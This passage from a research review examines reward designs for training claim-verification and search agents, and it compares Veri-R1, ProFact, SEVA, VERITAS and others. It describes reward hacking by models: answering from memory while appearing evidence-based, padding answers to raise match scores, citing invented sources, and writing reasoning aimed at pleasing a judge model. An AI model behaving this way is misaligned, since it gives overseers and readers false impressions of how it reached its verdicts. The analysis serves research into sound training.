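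After the 2018 competition, its organizers and volunteers from the teams did this for 618 claims. They found 308 new evidence sets for claims already labelled as supported or refuted, and 280 of these sets were single sentences. They also found 87 NEI claims that the new evidence could settle, 44 as supported and 43 as refuted. These numbers overstate the problem for the dataset as a whole, because the sample favored claims that many systems had got wrong, but they do show that the gaps affect labels as well as citations. If a policy found evidence supporting a claim labelled NEI during training and answered SUPPORT, it would lose the 2 verdict points it would have earned by missing the evidence and answering NEI. Incomplete annotation therefore adds to the incentive to answer NEI.

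The problem is larger for *AVeriTeC*, whose evidence comes from the open web. For a claim about drinking in South Africa, one annotator might record the country's rank within Africa and another its average consumption in liters. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second set of annotators find evidence for 100 claims and compared it with the first set's. The average similarity of the questions and answers was 0.22, below the 0.25 cutoff for systems. They found that annotators of the low-scoring claims had often used different sources for the same verdict or worded equivalent questions differently.

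Systems can score higher than the second annotators on this measure. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning system in the 2024 competition averaged 0.34. The claims were different, so the comparison is rough, but the higher score probably doesn't mean that the system gathered better evidence than people did. Systems could submit up to ten question-answer pairs per claim, while annotators recorded fewer than three on average. Most systems also searched a store of documents that the organizers had assembled partly by searching for the gold questions and answers. The organizers acknowledge that this store makes it harder to find evidence by other routes. ProFact also searches such a store.

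When a gold list omits a sound sentence, every rollout that cites that sentence for the same claim loses points. Because the error repeats, it doesn't tend to average out over training as random noise does. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes the opposite error in rewards for writing code, where a test suite accepts the same wrong programs every time they appear.

Filtering can remove many claims whose recorded evidence is doubtful, like the one that cites a motorcycle as evidence about an event. He and colleagues gave GPT-4o each claim with its gold evidence and some surrounding sentences, and kept the claim only if the model chose exactly the gold label and the gold items. About 70% of the claims passed. This filter can't reveal a good sentence elsewhere in the collection, because GPT-4o saw only the sentences supplied. Veri-R1 also trains on FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER,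 so the counts for *FEVER* don't apply directly to it.

### Matching words instead of identifiers

ProFact compares text instead of identifiers, so an answer that didn't come from any page can earn full credit. In Yang and colleagues' algorithm, the policy may search or answer at each step, so it can answer without searching first.

Suppose the gold pair is "Where did Mary Shelley die? London." The only useful page the policy retrieves puts her death at her home in Chester Square and doesn't name the city. With the question copied exactly, METEOR gives these scores:

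| Answer to "Where did Mary Shelley die?" | Does the retrieved page support it? | METEOR score |
|---|---|---|
| "London." | No, it comes from memory | 1.00 |
| "Rome." | No, and it is false | 0.83 |
| "No answer could be found." | Not applicable | 0.78 |
| "At her home in Chester Square." | Yes | 0.77 |

The only answer based on the page scores lowest because its extra words match none of the gold words. Short answers exaggerate this effect, since five of the six gold words here already appear in the question. With longer answers, words from the question would account for less of the score.

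Suppose the whole claim has two gold pairs, this one and "Who wrote Frankenstein? Mary Shelley." A policy that reproduced both from memory and returned SUPPORT would score about 2.99 of the 3 points without searching.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the score from which ProFact takes its matching rule. Only 53% of *AVeriTeC*'s gold answers are quoted directly from a source, so systems have to be free to write their own, and the score can't detect answers that the sources don't support. They also tested an early version of ChatGPT without any search. It correctly labelled as supported a claim that a cup of dandelion greens provides 535% of the recommended daily vitamin K, but the US Department of Agriculture statement it gave as evidence doesn't exist. The missing sources lowered ChatGPT's score over the whole test, but it still gave the right verdict with evidence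 above the cutoff for 10% of claims, against 15% for a baseline that did search.

Retrieval can fail even when the policy searches well. Papelo, which also entered the *AVeriTeC* competition, found that for 297 of 500 development claims, the text of at least one gold document in the document store had not been extracted properly. On such a claim, a policy that relies only on readable text may score lower than one that has memorized the answer.

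ProFact does not penalize padding and can even reward it. A policy that produces only "Where did Mary Shelley die? London." gets a match of 0.50 against the two gold pairs. If it repeats that pair, the copy is compared with the other gold pair, and the match rises to 0.68 because both contain the words "Mary Shelley".

Papelo's results show the same effect. *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024) reports that the team paraphrased questions to reach five pairs per claim. Without the paraphrases, the share of correct labels hardly changed, but the AVeriTeC score fell by more than half. Repeating pairs recovered part of the loss. ProFact's five-question limit in evaluation caps this padding but does not remove the incentive for it.

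Better measures of meaning could fix some of these problems. *Ev2R* (2024) proposes splitting the evidence into individual facts and comparing those with the reference, so that wording matters less. But an answer that states the right facts from memory would still score well unless it was also checked against the retrieved documents.

### Does sound work still earn the most?

A defender of these rewards can reply that fully sound work still earns the maximum of 4, with or without the gate, and that an unsupported verdict always scores at least one point less. A policy that maximized the reward would therefore cite the gold evidence wherever it could, and unsupported verdicts would only be a temporary phase in training.

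The reply is correct for claims with complete gold lists, but GRPO can only reinforce rollouts that the policy produces. If 1% of rollouts for a hard claim are fully sound, a group of eight, the size ProFact uses, has about an 8% chance of containing one. In the other 92% of groups, GRPO reinforces the highest-scoring unsound rollouts. Without the gate, one of these can be a lucky guess, and reinforcing it makes the policy more likely to guess again. Training may end before sound rollouts become common enough to offset this effect.

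A table of single attempts doesn't show the trade-offs a policy faces between accuracy and evidence. Without the gate, one percentage point of verdict accuracy adds as much reward as two points of evidence overlap. If a policy could gain 10 points of accuracy by relying more on memory, but lost 15 points of overlap, its average reward would rise by 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05. A policy that did both perfectly would still get the maximum of 4, but a small model with three searches may not be able to. The gate removes most of this trade-off for supported and refuted claims, because a correct verdict on those claims earns nothing without evidence.

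Even with the gate, a rollout that decides from memory and cites perfectly earns the same top score of 4 as one that decides from the evidence, provided its memory is right. If its memory is wrong, it earns only the 2 points for its citations, while the rollout that follows the evidence still earns 4. The reward favors using the evidence only on claims where memory is wrong, and a training set about famous books and people may not contain many of them.

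## Experiments that change the reward for claim verifiers

The most direct way to test a reward term is to train the same model with and without it. If nothing else differs, and the gap between the two models' results is larger than the variation between repeated runs, the term caused the gap. Researchers have made several such comparisons for claim verification since late 2025, mostly with small models and apparently with a single run of each version.

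### What Veri-R1 learned

He and colleagues trained two models of about 3 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, with the gated reward and at most three searches per claim. The training claims came from FEVEROUS, which uses tables as well as text, and EX-FEVER, whose claims need several pieces of evidence. Claims from both datasets had been filtered to keep only those GPT-4o got fully right. They tested the models on other claims from these two datasets and on three datasets not used in training: FEVER, SciFact (scientific claims) and HOVER (claims that combine facts from two Wikipedia pages).

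The results include three kinds of accuracy. Label accuracy counts correct verdicts, verification accuracy counts correct verdicts that cite all the gold evidence, and joint accuracy also requires that they cite nothing else. The table shows Qwen's results before and after training.

| Dataset | Label accuracy | Verification accuracy | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 49.6% → 61.2% | 24.2% → 36.3% | 16.9% → 28.9% |
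| EX-FEVER | 42.7% → 61.1% | 19.9% → 32.5% | 17.6% → 31.7% |
| FEVER | 62.8% → 69.6% | 47.2% → 55.9% | 19.0% → 49.1% |
| SciFact | 54.4% → 63.4% | 37.3% → 43.2% | 22.8% → 38.8% |
| HOVER | 62.3% → 63.7% | 50.5% → 55.1% | 46.3% → 53.7% |

Llama improved on every measure too. On *FEVER*, its joint accuracy rose from 13.1% to 40.1% and its label accuracy from 53.8% to 68.4%.

Qwen's joint accuracy on *FEVER* rose by 30 points, but its verification accuracy rose by less than 9. Most of the joint gain therefore came from dropping surplus citations. Before training, 93% of Qwen's correct and fully evidenced verdicts on supported and refuted claims also included surplus citations, compared with 18% afterwards. The reward's penalty for surplus citations is small, but GRPO's rescaling can turn it into a clear advantage for rollouts that avoid them when the rollouts differ in nothing else.

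Trained Qwen beat GPT-4o on *FEVER*'s joint accuracy, 49.1% to 41.1%. GPT-4o gave more correct verdicts (74.3%) and more often backed them with all the gold evidence (60.4%). Its joint accuracy was lower because it cited more extra items, which Veri-R1's reward had trained Qwen to avoid.

Many of the trained Qwen model's correct verdicts still lacked the right evidence. On FEVEROUS, it got 61.2% of verdicts right, but only 28.9% of its answers had both the right verdict and exactly the gold evidence. The difference between these figures understates the problem, because the 28.9% includes correct "not enough information" verdicts regardless of the evidence cited. On supported and refuted claims alone, 30% of the model's correct verdicts cited exactly the gold evidence, and 46% cited all of it, with or without additional evidence.

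The second figure was 30% before training, so training did help on FEVEROUS. It also rose from 21% to 26% on EX-FEVER and from 66% to 73% on FEVER, but fell from 48% to 39% on SciFact. On EX-FEVER, the share of supported and refuted claims that got a correct verdict without all the gold evidence grew from 34% to 43%, because verdicts improved faster than citations. Some of these verdicts may rest on sound evidence that the annotators missed, but the gate didn't make such verdicts rarer. One possible reason is that the model learned to judge claims better where it found the evidence, and this skill carried over to claims where it didn't.

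These comparisons measure the effect of the whole training process, including practice with the search tool and the output format, so finding out what a particular reward term did requires removing it. He and colleagues also trained Qwen with the same reward but supplied the evidence instead of letting it search, and this version reached a joint accuracy of only 30.1% on *FEVER*. Fine-tuning Qwen to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4o left its joint accuracy almost unchanged, at 19.9%.

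### Removing the evidence term or the gate

He and colleagues removed the evidence term while training Qwen and tracked the evidence score, which is the overlap between cited and gold items. The score rose for about 40 training steps and then fell, whereas it kept rising with the term in place. The term evidently matters, but Qwen may have either stopped citing gold evidence or started padding its citations with extra items. If the gate was still active, Qwen still had to cite all the gold evidence to earn full verdict points, but extra citations no longer reduced its reward. Padding would then have been the best strategy, and it lowers the overlap just as missing evidence does. The published curves for this test show only the overlap, so readers can't tell from them which happened.

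The second test removed the gate and kept the evidence term. Without the gate, both models had lower verification accuracy throughout training. Qwen's coverage, the share of its answers that cited all the gold evidence, dropped sharply after about 60 steps. It gradually recovered but stayed below that of the gated version. He et al. conclude that the model had learned a shortcut and that the gate prevents reward hacking.

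The reward arithmetic could explain both the drop and the recovery, since ungated training can favor lucky guesses early on and better citations once most verdicts are right. But this explanation comes after the fact, and a temporary instability in one training run could produce a similar curve. Showing reward hacking in Skalse and colleagues' sense would require evidence that the reward rose while coverage fell. For this test, He and colleagues plot verification accuracy and coverage, but not the reward or label accuracy. They also describe the sharp drop only for Qwen. Training each version with several random seeds would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

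### Does training push the model toward NEI?

Veri-R1's gate exempts NEI claims, which should encourage models to answer NEI when gold evidence is hard to find. Accuracy on each label partly tests this, and the table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost in training. He and colleagues' appendix lists some of these accuracies under the wrong dataset or model, so they are reassigned here to make their averages match the overall results.

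| Dataset | Qwen, SUPPORT | Qwen, REFUTE | Qwen, NEI | Llama, SUPPORT | Llama, REFUTE | Llama, NEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | +1.0 | +29.3 | +4.8 | +16.7 | +22.8 | −4.1 |
| EX-FEVER | +1.9 | +28.1 | +25.1 | +12.2 | +44.5 | +9.5 |
| FEVER | +7.3 | +8.3 | +4.7 | +11.3 | +30.3 | +2.3 |
| SciFact | −3.0 | +3.4 | +26.6 | −17.7 | +42.6 | +32.1 |

SciFact fits the prediction best. Both models got better at its NEI claims and worse at its supported ones, and almost all of Qwen's overall improvement there came from NEI claims. Qwen's results also follow the predicted pattern across datasets. Its NEI accuracy rose most on EX-FEVER and SciFact, where, after training, it gave a correct verdict with all the gold evidence on only 15% and 20% of the supported and refuted claims. On FEVEROUS and FEVER, where the figures were 32% and 56%, its NEI accuracy rose by less than 5 points.

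Other results don't fit. Llama rarely found all the evidence on FEVEROUS either, yet its NEI accuracy fell. REFUTE improved more than NEI in seven of the eight comparisons, so the most consistent change was that both models got better at recognizing false claims, which they had been weak at initially.

The prediction is about how often a model wrongly answers NEI, which accuracy on NEI claims doesn't measure. A table of predicted against gold labels would show it, and training without the exemption would show whether the exemption is responsible. He and colleagues suggest a more favorable explanation, that online training encourages cautious predictions based on evidence, but their results are compatible with either explanation.

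NEI claims account for more than half of Qwen's gain in joint accuracy on EX-FEVER and SciFact. The evaluation doesn't check evidence on those claims, so that part of the gain reflects only more correct verdicts. The evaluation also seems to skip the evidence check on HOVER's "not supported" claims, since their joint and label accuracies are identical for every model.

### ProFact with and without its stage rewards

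ProFact's stage rewards give a model points for matching the annotators' questions and answers. To test these rewards, Yang and colleagues trained four Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with the full reward, and again with only the point for the verdict. They tested both versions of each model on the 500 development claims of *AVeriTeC*. The last column divides the third column by the second to give the share of correct verdicts whose evidence cleared the similarity cutoff of 0.25.

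| Model | Correct verdicts, full reward → verdict only | Correct verdict and adequate evidence | Share of correct verdicts with adequate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.8% → 64.6% | 47.8% → 34.4% | 69% → 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2% → 62.8% | 48.0% → 31.0% | 68% → 49% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.6% → 66.0% | 46.2% → 39.0% | 66% → 59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3% → 64.2% | 46.4% → 35.4% | 66% → 55% |

Without the stage rewards, verdict accuracy was 4 to 7 percentage points lower, and the share of claims with both a correct verdict and adequate evidence was 7 to 17 points lower. Measuring only verdict accuracy would have missed most of the difference. With 500 claims, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points, so any one of the smaller accuracy differences could be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain why accuracy was lower for all four models.

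The evidence result is harder to interpret because the test and the reward both rely on METEOR and so measure nearly the same thing. Average similarity was between 0.257 and 0.279 without the stage rewards, just above the cutoff, and between 0.300 and 0.311 with them. A small average increase could therefore move many claims above the cutoff, and the models with larger increases in similarity also had larger increases in the share of claims with adequate evidence. Either better research or learning to phrase questions as the annotators did would produce this pattern. The improvement in verdicts is more convincing because the stage rewards don't directly reward correct verdicts.

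This comparison also doesn't show that rewarding the verdict alone makes evidence worse, because that would require knowing how the models did before training. The closest available comparison is InFact, a fact-checking workflow that prompts the same four models without training them. Its average similarity ranged from 0.263 to 0.291, close to the verdict-only results. This suggests that verdict-only training neither improved the evidence nor made it much worse, though the comparison is rough because InFact works differently from ProFact.

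The training algorithm can matter as much as the reward. Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on the full reward with PPO instead of GRPO. With PPO, 31.0% of claims had both a correct verdict and adequate evidence, compared with 47.8% with GRPO. GRPO reached 34.4% even without any stage rewards. How much an evidence term helps in one setup is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help in another.

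### Training on verdicts alone

OpenFC's reward contains no score for evidence. Its ablations vary other parts and start from a model already trained on example rollouts. Plain GRPO raised accuracy on *AVeriTeC* from 66.2% to 71.6%, but macro-F1 fell from 46.5 to 37.8. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each label and weights all labels equally, so a model that neglects rare labels scores poorly. On ClaimPlus, a set of recent claims outside the training data, accuracy fell from 62.5% to 52.5%.

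The likely cause is that the model learned to favor common labels. Half of the claims used for reinforcement learning were refuted and only 7% were NEI. Wang and colleagues therefore multiplied the advantages on NEI claims by 1.5 and those on claims with conflicting evidence by 1.2. Without this change, the average size of the advantages on NEI claims approached zero during training, which happens when all the rollouts for a claim earn the same reward. Multiplying an advantage of zero has no effect, so the change can only help when a claim's rollouts earn different rewards. The change alone raised macro-F1 on *AVeriTeC* to only 41.4, but combining it with the bonus for efficient tool use raised the score to 52.2.

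Without the reweighting, the tool bonus had the side effect of reducing page visits from about two per claim to 0.59, while searches increased from 6.0 to 7.6. The model was therefore relying mostly on the short extracts in search results. The bonus counts a search and a page visit as one call each, so it doesn't favor reading a page over running another search. Accuracy on the numerical claims in the QuanTemp++ dataset nevertheless rose from 73.6% to 85.7%. A verdict score doesn't measure whether the verifier opened its sources, which readers of a fact-check might reasonably care about.

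With both changes, page visits recovered to 2.35 per claim. On QuanTemp++, exact repeats fell from 8.27% of searches and page visits before reinforcement learning to 0.19% in the final model. Each retrieval also returned slightly more new information. These figures measure novelty, and a new page can still be irrelevant. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the evidence in the final rationales supports the verdicts, and their ablations use one run per version.

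In some settings, training a model only on verdicts also improves the evidence it cites. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model this way to judge whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Verdict accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, and the overlap between cited and gold passages, measured as F1, rose from 0.493 to 0.564. The share of quotations that appear word for word in the contract rose from 59.7% to 72.9%.

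They suggest this happened because the model could already find relevant passages but often gave the wrong verdict. A "not mentioned" verdict comes with no citations, so correcting it to "supports" also leads the model to cite the relevant passages. However, this experiment trained the model to imitate recorded verdicts and did not use reinforcement learning. The examples contained no citations, so training couldn't directly reinforce bad citations, as GRPO can with an outcome-only reward.

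Nayakanti and colleagues' second method comes closer to that situation. They had models produce several attempts per statement, discarded those with the wrong verdict and trained on one of the rest. If they had used the first remaining attempt, 17% of the training examples for statements with recorded evidence would have cited no gold passage. Choosing the attempt whose quotations best matched the text of the contract reduced this to 10%, without any human evidence labels. The resulting model had an evidence overlap of 0.556, about the same as the verdict-only model, but its accuracy was lower, at 79.7%. They ran each method once on one dataset, so the results are only weak evidence about which is better.

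### Rewards for well-formed reasoning

Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to decide whether a source document supports a claim. Besides a verdict and a confidence level, its output pairs phrases from the claim with phrases from the source, lists reasoning steps and, if it rejects the claim, names the type of error and suggests a correction. The main reward is

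reward = 0.10 × format + 0.30 × alignment + 0.30 × reasoning + 0.15 × verdict + 0.15 × diagnosis

Alignment refers to the paired phrases, and diagnosis refers to the error type and correction. A small additional term rewards confidence in a correct verdict and penalizes confidence in a wrong one.

Yuan and colleagues compared the full reward with a reward for the verdict alone, training with each for 350 steps. On ClearFacts, a test set of 1,590 claims, the model's macro-F1 was 64.9 before reinforcement learning and 69.0 after training with the full reward. The share of outputs in the correct format rose from 72% to 100%, and the alignment score rose from 0.917 to 0.997. With the verdict-only reward, all three figures stayed near their starting levels.

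The alignment score of 0.997 reflects only the form of the evidence. An entry gets full marks if it contains a phrase from the claim, a phrase attributed to the source and a valid status such as "match", with both phrases of acceptable length. The formula doesn't check whether the second phrase appears in the source. The reasoning score likewise checks whether each step has a valid judgment, an explanation of at least 10 characters and some quoted evidence. An invented quotation can therefore earn full marks on both scores, which together carry 60% of the weight. Verdicts did improve on this test, but the alignment score is no evidence that the citations became more accurate.

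Yuan and colleagues' explanation for the failure of the verdict-only reward may also be wrong. They argue that most outputs in a group scored 0, which left GRPO almost nothing to compare. Yet they report an average reward of about 0.4, and at that level GRPO's formula gives tiny advantages only if nearly every group is all right or all wrong. If three outputs in a group of eight are correct, each correct output gets an advantage of +1.29 and the others get −0.77. The largest positive advantage they report for this run is 0.12, but any group of eight with both right and wrong outputs should include an advantage of at least 0.38. The recorded values may use another scale, or something else may have gone wrong in the run. Plain GRPO did improve OpenFC's accuracy on all three datasets it trained on, so a verdict-only reward doesn't always prevent learning.

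Changing the weights had a smaller effect. Macro-F1 was 67.2 when alignment, reasoning and format together carried 90% of the weight, 69.0 at 70%, 68.1 at 50% and 66.8 at 30%. On 1,590 claims, a difference of about a point is within sampling error, so the results support a mixed reward but don't show which mixture is best.

SEVA's reward also creates a bias toward rejecting claims. After training, the model wrongly rejected 35.9% of supported claims, up from 31.8%, although it also caught more unsupported ones. The reward's diagnosis term helps explain this bias. A wrong rejection that includes an error type still earns 0.3 on the diagnosis scale, while a wrong acceptance that names no error earns 0. If we ignore the confidence term, accepting a claim earns more reward on average only when the claim has more than about a 54% chance of being supported. Like Veri-R1's NEI exemption, the diagnosis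 term makes one verdict safer when the model is unsure.

### Rewards for coverage and necessity

Some newer systems try to reward evidence for what it contributes. *Sparse Evidence Can Suffice* (2026) describes an agent that looks for misinformation in videos. Its reward includes a bonus for covering enough of the evidence and penalties for unnecessary steps. With the full reward, the agent read fewer than eight pieces of evidence per video. Without the bonus, it read about seven and was less accurate on both test datasets. Without the penalties, it read about eleven and was still less accurate than with the full reward. The bonus seems to have worked partly by keeping the agent from stopping too early on genuine videos, where no single contradiction determines the verdict.

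In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) reward each question for its effect on the verdict. A judge model decides the claim from the verifier's answers, then decides it again with one answer removed. The question earns 1 if the removal makes a correct verdict wrong, 0.5 if the verdict is correct both times, and −1 if the removal corrects a wrong verdict. The attempt gets the lowest score of any of its questions. When they instead asked the judge to rate each question's relevance, it gave almost every question about 0.9, even tangential ones.

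The necessity term comes closer to testing whether evidence matters than a comparison with a gold list does. But it tests whether the judge needs the answer to a question, and the verifier may have reached its verdict in some other way. It can also give thorough work a lower score, because if one false detail is enough to refute a claim, a question that correctly checks another detail is redundant and limits the attempt's score to 0.5. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this and six other reward terms averaged 86.3% balanced accuracy on datasets like those it trained on and 69.8% on others, but these averages don't isolate the effect of the necessity term.

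A verifier can perform well on the usual measures and still make little use of its evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) tests fine-tuning that includes examples with the evidence removed, so that the model learns not to answer from memory. On FEVER, the resulting model scored 99.06 on a measure of dependence on evidence, compared with 10.75 with standard fine-tuning, while fact-checking performance differed much less. Because gold lists can be incomplete, removing only the annotated evidence can leave other supporting passages behind, and the model then learns to answer as if they weren't there. Without a step that compensates for this, the F1 score for evidence selection on Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate, fell from 66.68 to 41.26.

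## Experiments that reward reasoning and citations scored by a judge model

Rewards for a model's reasoning usually come from a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. Most experiments with these rewards use question-answering agents that search for evidence before they answer.

These question-answering experiments are relevant to claim verification because both tasks have an easily checked answer and evidence that an outcome-only reward ignores. An agent answering "In which city did the author of *Frankenstein* die?" needs the same two facts as a verifier checking the claim that the author of *Frankenstein* died in London, and either can answer from memory instead of finding evidence. Lucky guesses are a bigger problem in claim verification, because a verifier chooses from only three verdicts, while the agent chooses from thousands of cities. Rewarding sound reasoning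 may therefore matter more in claim verification than it did in these experiments.

### Three checks on a search agent

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) proposed three checks for agents like Search-R1, which learned through reinforcement learning to alternate between reasoning and searching. Such an agent writes a thought, sends a query and receives text, repeating these steps until it gives an answer.

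The search check measures whether each query follows from the thought before it. Zhou and colleagues scored this with a natural language inference model, which tests whether the thought implies the query. They also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge, because a test of strict implication can miss sensible searches.

In the reading check, the judge receives a retrieved text and the thought that follows it, and fails the thought if it ignores the text, contradicts it or adds unsupported claims.

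The answer check tests whether the final answer follows from the last thought. The inference model often rejected coherent pairs when the answer was only a word or two, so Zhou and colleagues instead checked whether the answer appears word for word in the thought.

An agent passes all three checks if it notes that it needs Mary Shelley's place of death, searches for it, reads Shelley-8, writes "Shelley-8 gives London" and answers "London". If it starts another search without mentioning what Shelley-8 contains, it fails the reading check.

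Zhou and colleagues applied the checks to agents that other researchers had trained on outcome rewards. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one page, Search-R1 scored 0.817 on the search check and 0.774 on the answer check, but only 0.564 on the reading check, where 1 means that every thought passed. ReSearch had the highest reading score, 0.586. Accuracy did not reliably predict these scores. DeSA-7B answered 42.4% of the questions correctly, almost as many as Search-R1 (43.3%), but scored 0.160 on the reading check.

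The audit shows that agents with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how they treat what they retrieve, at least in their written reasoning. It didn't include the same models before training, so it doesn't show that outcome-only training caused the low scores.

### Rewarding the use of retrieved text

VERITAS, Zhou and colleagues' training method, adds two of the checks to the reward:

reward = exact match + 0.05 × reading check + 0.02 × answer check

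Exact match is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. They left out the search check because Search-R1 already did well on it, though DeSA-7B scored only 0.256 on HotpotQA. If both checks run from 0 to 1, a correct answer gets a reward of at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.07. They trained with PPO, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't rescale rewards within a group of rollouts, so the weights on these checks stay small.

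Claude 3.7 Sonnet was too slow and expensive to judge every thought during training, so Zhou and colleagues had it label 27,000 pairs, each containing retrieved text and a thought. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 24,000 of these pairs to reproduce Claude's labels. One of the researchers labelled 100 pairs by hand. The Qwen judge agreed with 91% of these labels and Claude with 85%, but 100 labels from one person are too few to show which judge is better.

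They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same way as Search-R1, but with the new reward. In most versions, they rewarded only correct answers during the first pass through the training data, then gradually increased the weights on the checks over the next half pass. The table gives averages over seven question sets.

| Reward | Exact match | Reading check | Answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
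| Correct answer only (Search-R1) | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Correct answer and format | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| Correct answer and reading check | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| Correct answer and answer check | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| Correct answer and both checks | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |
| Correct answer and reading check, from the start | 0.433 | 0.766 | Not reported |

Rewarding the reading check raised the average score on that check from 0.608 to 0.697, and exact match from 0.431 to 0.447. Three training runs with different random seeds gave exact-match averages between 0.442 and 0.446, so the result seems stable, although the outcome-only baseline comes from a single run.

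Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agent became more accurate because it used evidence better. Results on the individual question sets support this explanation less strongly. Exact match rose most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, from 0.381 to 0.423, but the reading score there barely changed, from 0.349 to 0.354. The format reward raised exact match on the same set to 0.413 while the reading score fell to 0.190, so something other than better reading must account for much of the gain there.

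The reading scores also come from the same Qwen judge that supplied the reward, so part of the increase may reflect thoughts written in a way this judge tends to score highly. Zhou and colleagues used a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in their audit of existing agents, and its scores for Search-R1 were close to the Qwen judge's. But a judge can be less reliable on outputs from a policy trained to raise its scores than on ordinary outputs. The answer check avoids this problem because it only compares strings, and its results improved even when the reward didn't include it. But it is a weak test, because it shows only that the agent stated its answer before giving it.

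The format reward caused the largest drop. Zhou and colleagues read some of that agent's outputs and found that after retrieving text, it often restated what it needed to know and searched again. It tended to keep searching until it reached the search limit and had to answer, so its last thought rarely contained the answer. A format reward can confirm only that a thought is present, even if it contains no reasoning. Exact match rose slightly, so an evaluation of answers alone would have counted this as an improvement.

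Rewarding the reading check from the start produced the highest reading score, 0.766, but lost most of the gain in exact match. Zhou and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which the agent learned to satisfy the judge before it had explored different ways of answering. But its exact match of 0.433 is no worse than Search-R1's, so the early reward may have produced an agent that used its evidence better and was as accurate as one trained only on outcomes. A second judge could have helped distinguish these explanations. Weights above 0.05 also lowered accuracy, which suggests that the benefit depends on careful tuning.

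### Requiring a connected chain of citations

VERITAS judges each thought against the text before it, so an agent can do well while ignoring half of the question. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, describe such a case. A long question starts with a charity that funds three health organizations and leads, through a Canadian city and its bus station, to a scenic road. It asks which body took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent trained on outcomes alone found the road and gave the right answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, without identifying the charity or the city. Its last thought wondered whether the city was Ottawa or St. Paul. (It was Kingston, Ontario.)

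Their method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, pays for establishing the whole chain. Before training, a language model splits each question into single-fact requirements, with placeholders for the things the agent has to identify. The *Frankenstein* question would give two requirements, "Person A wrote *Frankenstein*" and "Person A died in City B", where City B is the answer. A judge model then helps to score each rollout in three steps:

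1. The judge reads the final response and notes which placeholders it names. A requirement counts only if the response names everything in it, here Mary Shelley and London.
2. A program collects the text that the agent saw from the pages it cites, up to 20 pages. The judge decides whether this text fully supports each requirement.
3. Starting from the answer, a program follows links between supported requirements that share a named person, place or thing. Only those it can reach count.

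The evidence score is the number of requirements that pass all three steps divided by the total. An agent that names Mary Shelley and London but cites only a page about her death gets 1/2. If it cites only a page about the novel, it gets 0. That page supports the first requirement, but no supported requirement mentions London, so nothing connects the author to the answer. Requiring this connection prevents an agent from earning points for true facts unrelated to its answer.

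The full reward combines this score with the outcome:

reward = 0.7 × outcome + 0.3 × outcome × (evidence score ÷ highest evidence score in the group)

The outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gate works in the opposite direction to Veri-R1's, because it withholds the points for evidence when the answer is wrong. A correct answer with no supported requirements still earns 0.7.

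Suppose three rollouts correctly answer "London" with evidence scores of 1, 1/2 and 0, and a fourth answers "Rome". The rewards are 1, 0.85, 0.7 and 0, and GRPO's advantages are about +0.95, +0.55, +0.16 and −1.66. Training still slightly reinforces the third rollout's unsupported answer. If the fourth rollout also gave the correct answer with a complete chain, the third's advantage would be about −1.51. As with a plain sum of verdict and evidence scores, the evidence influences training most once the agent usually answers correctly.

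Zhang and colleagues trained agents with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters and tested them on four sets of difficult web-search questions. The table shows the percentage of questions that versions of the smaller agent answered correctly when they had enough memory for long searches.

| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
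| Outcome only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| Full reward | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Without the naming step | 16.5 | 23.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 |
| Without the connection step | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| Evidence points for wrong answers too | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

Removing the connection step hurt more than removing the naming step. Zhang and colleagues report that without the connection step, the agents learned to satisfy isolated requirements with things unrelated to the answer. Raising the weight on the evidence score from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered accuracy on all four sets, including a drop from 50.2% to 42.4% on GAIA.

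Rewarding evidence when the answer was wrong made the agent perform worse on every set than an agent trained only on outcomes. In a group with few correct answers, a wrong answer with some supported requirements can score above the mean, and GRPO then reinforces the whole rollout. Veri-R1 also rewards evidence behind wrong verdicts, so it could have the same problem, though the risk is probably smaller because it rewards only gold items. Citation-aware Rubric Rewards doesn't require the agent to identify the right people and places, so a well-cited chain can lead to the wrong answer.

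Zhang and colleagues also compared the quality of evidence before and after outcome-only training, which the ProFact experiments did not do. They took BrowseComp questions that every version of the larger agent answered correctly and counted how many requirements each version met, out of an average of 10.1 per question.

| Larger agent | Pages cited | Requirements supported | Supported and connected |
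|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Outcome only | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Full reward | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

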